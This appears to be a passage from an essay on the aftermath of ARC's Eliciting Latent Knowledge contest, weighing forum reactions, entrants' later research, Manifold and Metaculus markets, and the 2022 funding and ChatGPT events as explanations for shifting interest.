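Judging by votes and comments, readers approved of ARC's new work but discussed it less than the contest results. Christiano's post on anomaly detection has 138 points, the same as the contest results, but only 22 comments to their 50. The post announcing the independence paper has 97 points and two comments. By comparison, Collin Burns's post about his probing paper has 244 points and 41 comments. Readers may have found ARC's new work hard to contribute to, or the contest results may have drawn extra comments from entrants who wanted to know why they didn't win.

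### What entrants wrote

No entrant appears to have said publicly that ARC's change made them stop, or that the new mathematics was too hard for them to take part. Most of the doubts people expressed came earlier and concerned ELK itself. On 1 May 2022 a forum user published *ELK shaving*, a pun on "yak shaving", which means doing an endless series of small tasks before the real one. The user called ELK "an incredibly narrow slice in reasoning space". Someone replied that the problem was far more general than ARC's presentation suggested, and that much of the report's length came from explaining why naive strategies fail. It isn't clear whether either had entered the contest.

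A clearer case is the entrant who accepted ARC's counterexample in the comments on the results and called the approach an interesting dead end. That entrant had a reason to stop that was unrelated to heuristic explanations. ARC's counterexamples covered most submissions, so many other entrants would have had the same reason at the same time.

Another entrant joined the contest shortly after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, and later reviewed the ELK report for LessWrong. This entrant found the report valuable mostly for showing how ARC proposed strategies and then broke them. That skill is useful for almost any other research problem, so an entrant could give up a strategy and still consider the contest worthwhile.

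There is also some evidence against a general loss of interest. Kumar and Varma joined the discussion of Christiano's post on anomaly detection more than eight months after publishing their own entry. In 2024, Marks still described his agenda as work on ELK, and in October 2025 he published a paper on hidden knowledge with Cywiński and colleagues.

The account that those who stayed moved to experiments fits Marks, Varma and Viteri, but not Hilton. The three may have moved for reasons unrelated to anything that happened in late 2022, however. Marks joined a mentoring program for AI safety researchers in the summer of 2022, and we can't tell from a paper's publication date when the researchers chose its subject.

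### Two judgments of the follow-up work

Two forum comments seem to disagree about what the contest led to. A LessWrong moderator, choosing a later ARC post to feature on the site, guessed that people had put hundreds of hours into ELK, along with perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars in incentives. But the moderator knew of no new idea among the submissions that anyone had judged incredibly promising. Someone reviewing ARC's original report wrote that there was no need to ask for follow-on work because there was already "tons", and pointed to the ELK tag. The reviewer was probably also an entrant, and so not disinterested.

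The moderator and the reviewer can both be right, because the moderator was judging the submitted solutions and the reviewer the amount of work on the problem. By the end of 2022 the index had 59 posts, including introductions, objections, questions about ARC's plans, and approaches that nobody had submitted. These all count as follow-on work, but they don't make any contest entry look better. The reviewer also wrote that ELK was, as far as they knew, still an open problem, which agrees with the moderator.

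The contest record supports the moderator's part of this. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 25 people collectively gave a 31% chance of a "yes" to *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022). The question resolved "no" on 9 March 2022, the day of the contest results.

Later work supports the reviewer's half, though much of it comes from people who aren't on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) list of winners. The index has four posts from March 2025 to March 2026 on "split personality training", a method meant to reveal a model's latent knowledge through an alternate personality. If someone had submitted it to ARC in 2022, it might well count as a sustained research line. Theoretical work has continued too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of designing an AI system that accurately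 reports its beliefs about the world. None of its five authors is on ARC's list.

In 2022 Jacob Pfau, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at New York University, opened a prediction market on the site Manifold about whether he would judge, four years later, that ELK research had produced an important result. It isn't due to resolve until 20 October 2026, and no early resolution turned up. A copy of the market page from September 2024 shows a 66% chance, and one from October 2025 shows 31%.

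That fall is weak evidence of lost confidence, because the market had only 12 traders at the earlier date and 14 at the later one, all betting play money. Its terms also combine whether ELK will be solved with whether it still matters. Pfau promised to answer "no" if solving ELK came to seem much less important to AI safety than he had thought in 2022, so the price could fall because people saw less need for a solution. He would very likely answer "yes" if someone showed that a refinement of an existing proposal, such as a contest entry, was enough to solve ELK. A better score on a benchmark would very likely not be enough for a "yes". He has since written that, in his experience, questions about AI on Manifold and Metaculus resolve much less neatly than most of those on Polymarket.

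Traders in a companion Manifold market, *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*, put the probability at 74% in July 2025. The market would resolve "no" if someone found a practical worst-case solution, if ELK proved easy in practice, or if researchers moved to a much simpler subproblem that turned out to be the crux for alignment. Neither market indicates whether contest entrants were the ones doing the work.

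### Why the dates don't settle the cause

Even an entrant who stopped in December 2022 would be hard to classify, because someone who moved from theory to language models that winter could have been responding to one or more of several events. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been large donors to AI safety, collapsed in early November. ARC's paper and Christiano's post came out in the second half of November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the paper on probing without labels appeared in December.

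The shortage of money particularly affected independent researchers. Bergal and colleagues write that the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less funding was available for such projects. They estimate that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund made earlier that year. Meanwhile, applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. An entrant without a job in the field may have been unable to pay for another year of work on ELK.

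Anyone who stopped in the spring of 2022 probably did so for other reasons. The Alignment Research Center had no plans to evaluate proposals made after 15 February, and in March entrants received their results and the counterexamples to their ideas. The timing therefore can't show whether people stopped because the prize money had ended or because they had lost confidence in their ideas.

A comparison with other researchers could separate some of the causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of entrants doing theoretical work fell from 60% to 20% between October 2022 and October 2023, while the share among alignment theorists who had worked on unrelated problems fell from 60% to 30%. ChatGPT and the funding shortage should have affected both groups, so the part of the decline that is specific to ELK would be

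$$(60 - 20) - (60 - 30) = 10 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This still wouldn't isolate ARC's influence, because the probing paper was also about ELK and gave entrants a new reason to run experiments.

Dated research plans would help more. If an entrant applied for a grant in October 2022 to extend a contest strategy, and applied again the next spring to probe language models, the change would fall in the right window and the second application might explain it. Dated drafts and code would show whether people kept working after their last public post. ARC could also ask its entrants. It would do best to ask first when they last worked on their entries, and only then mention heuristic explanations, since people who stopped for lack of time or money might otherwise blame the mathematics.
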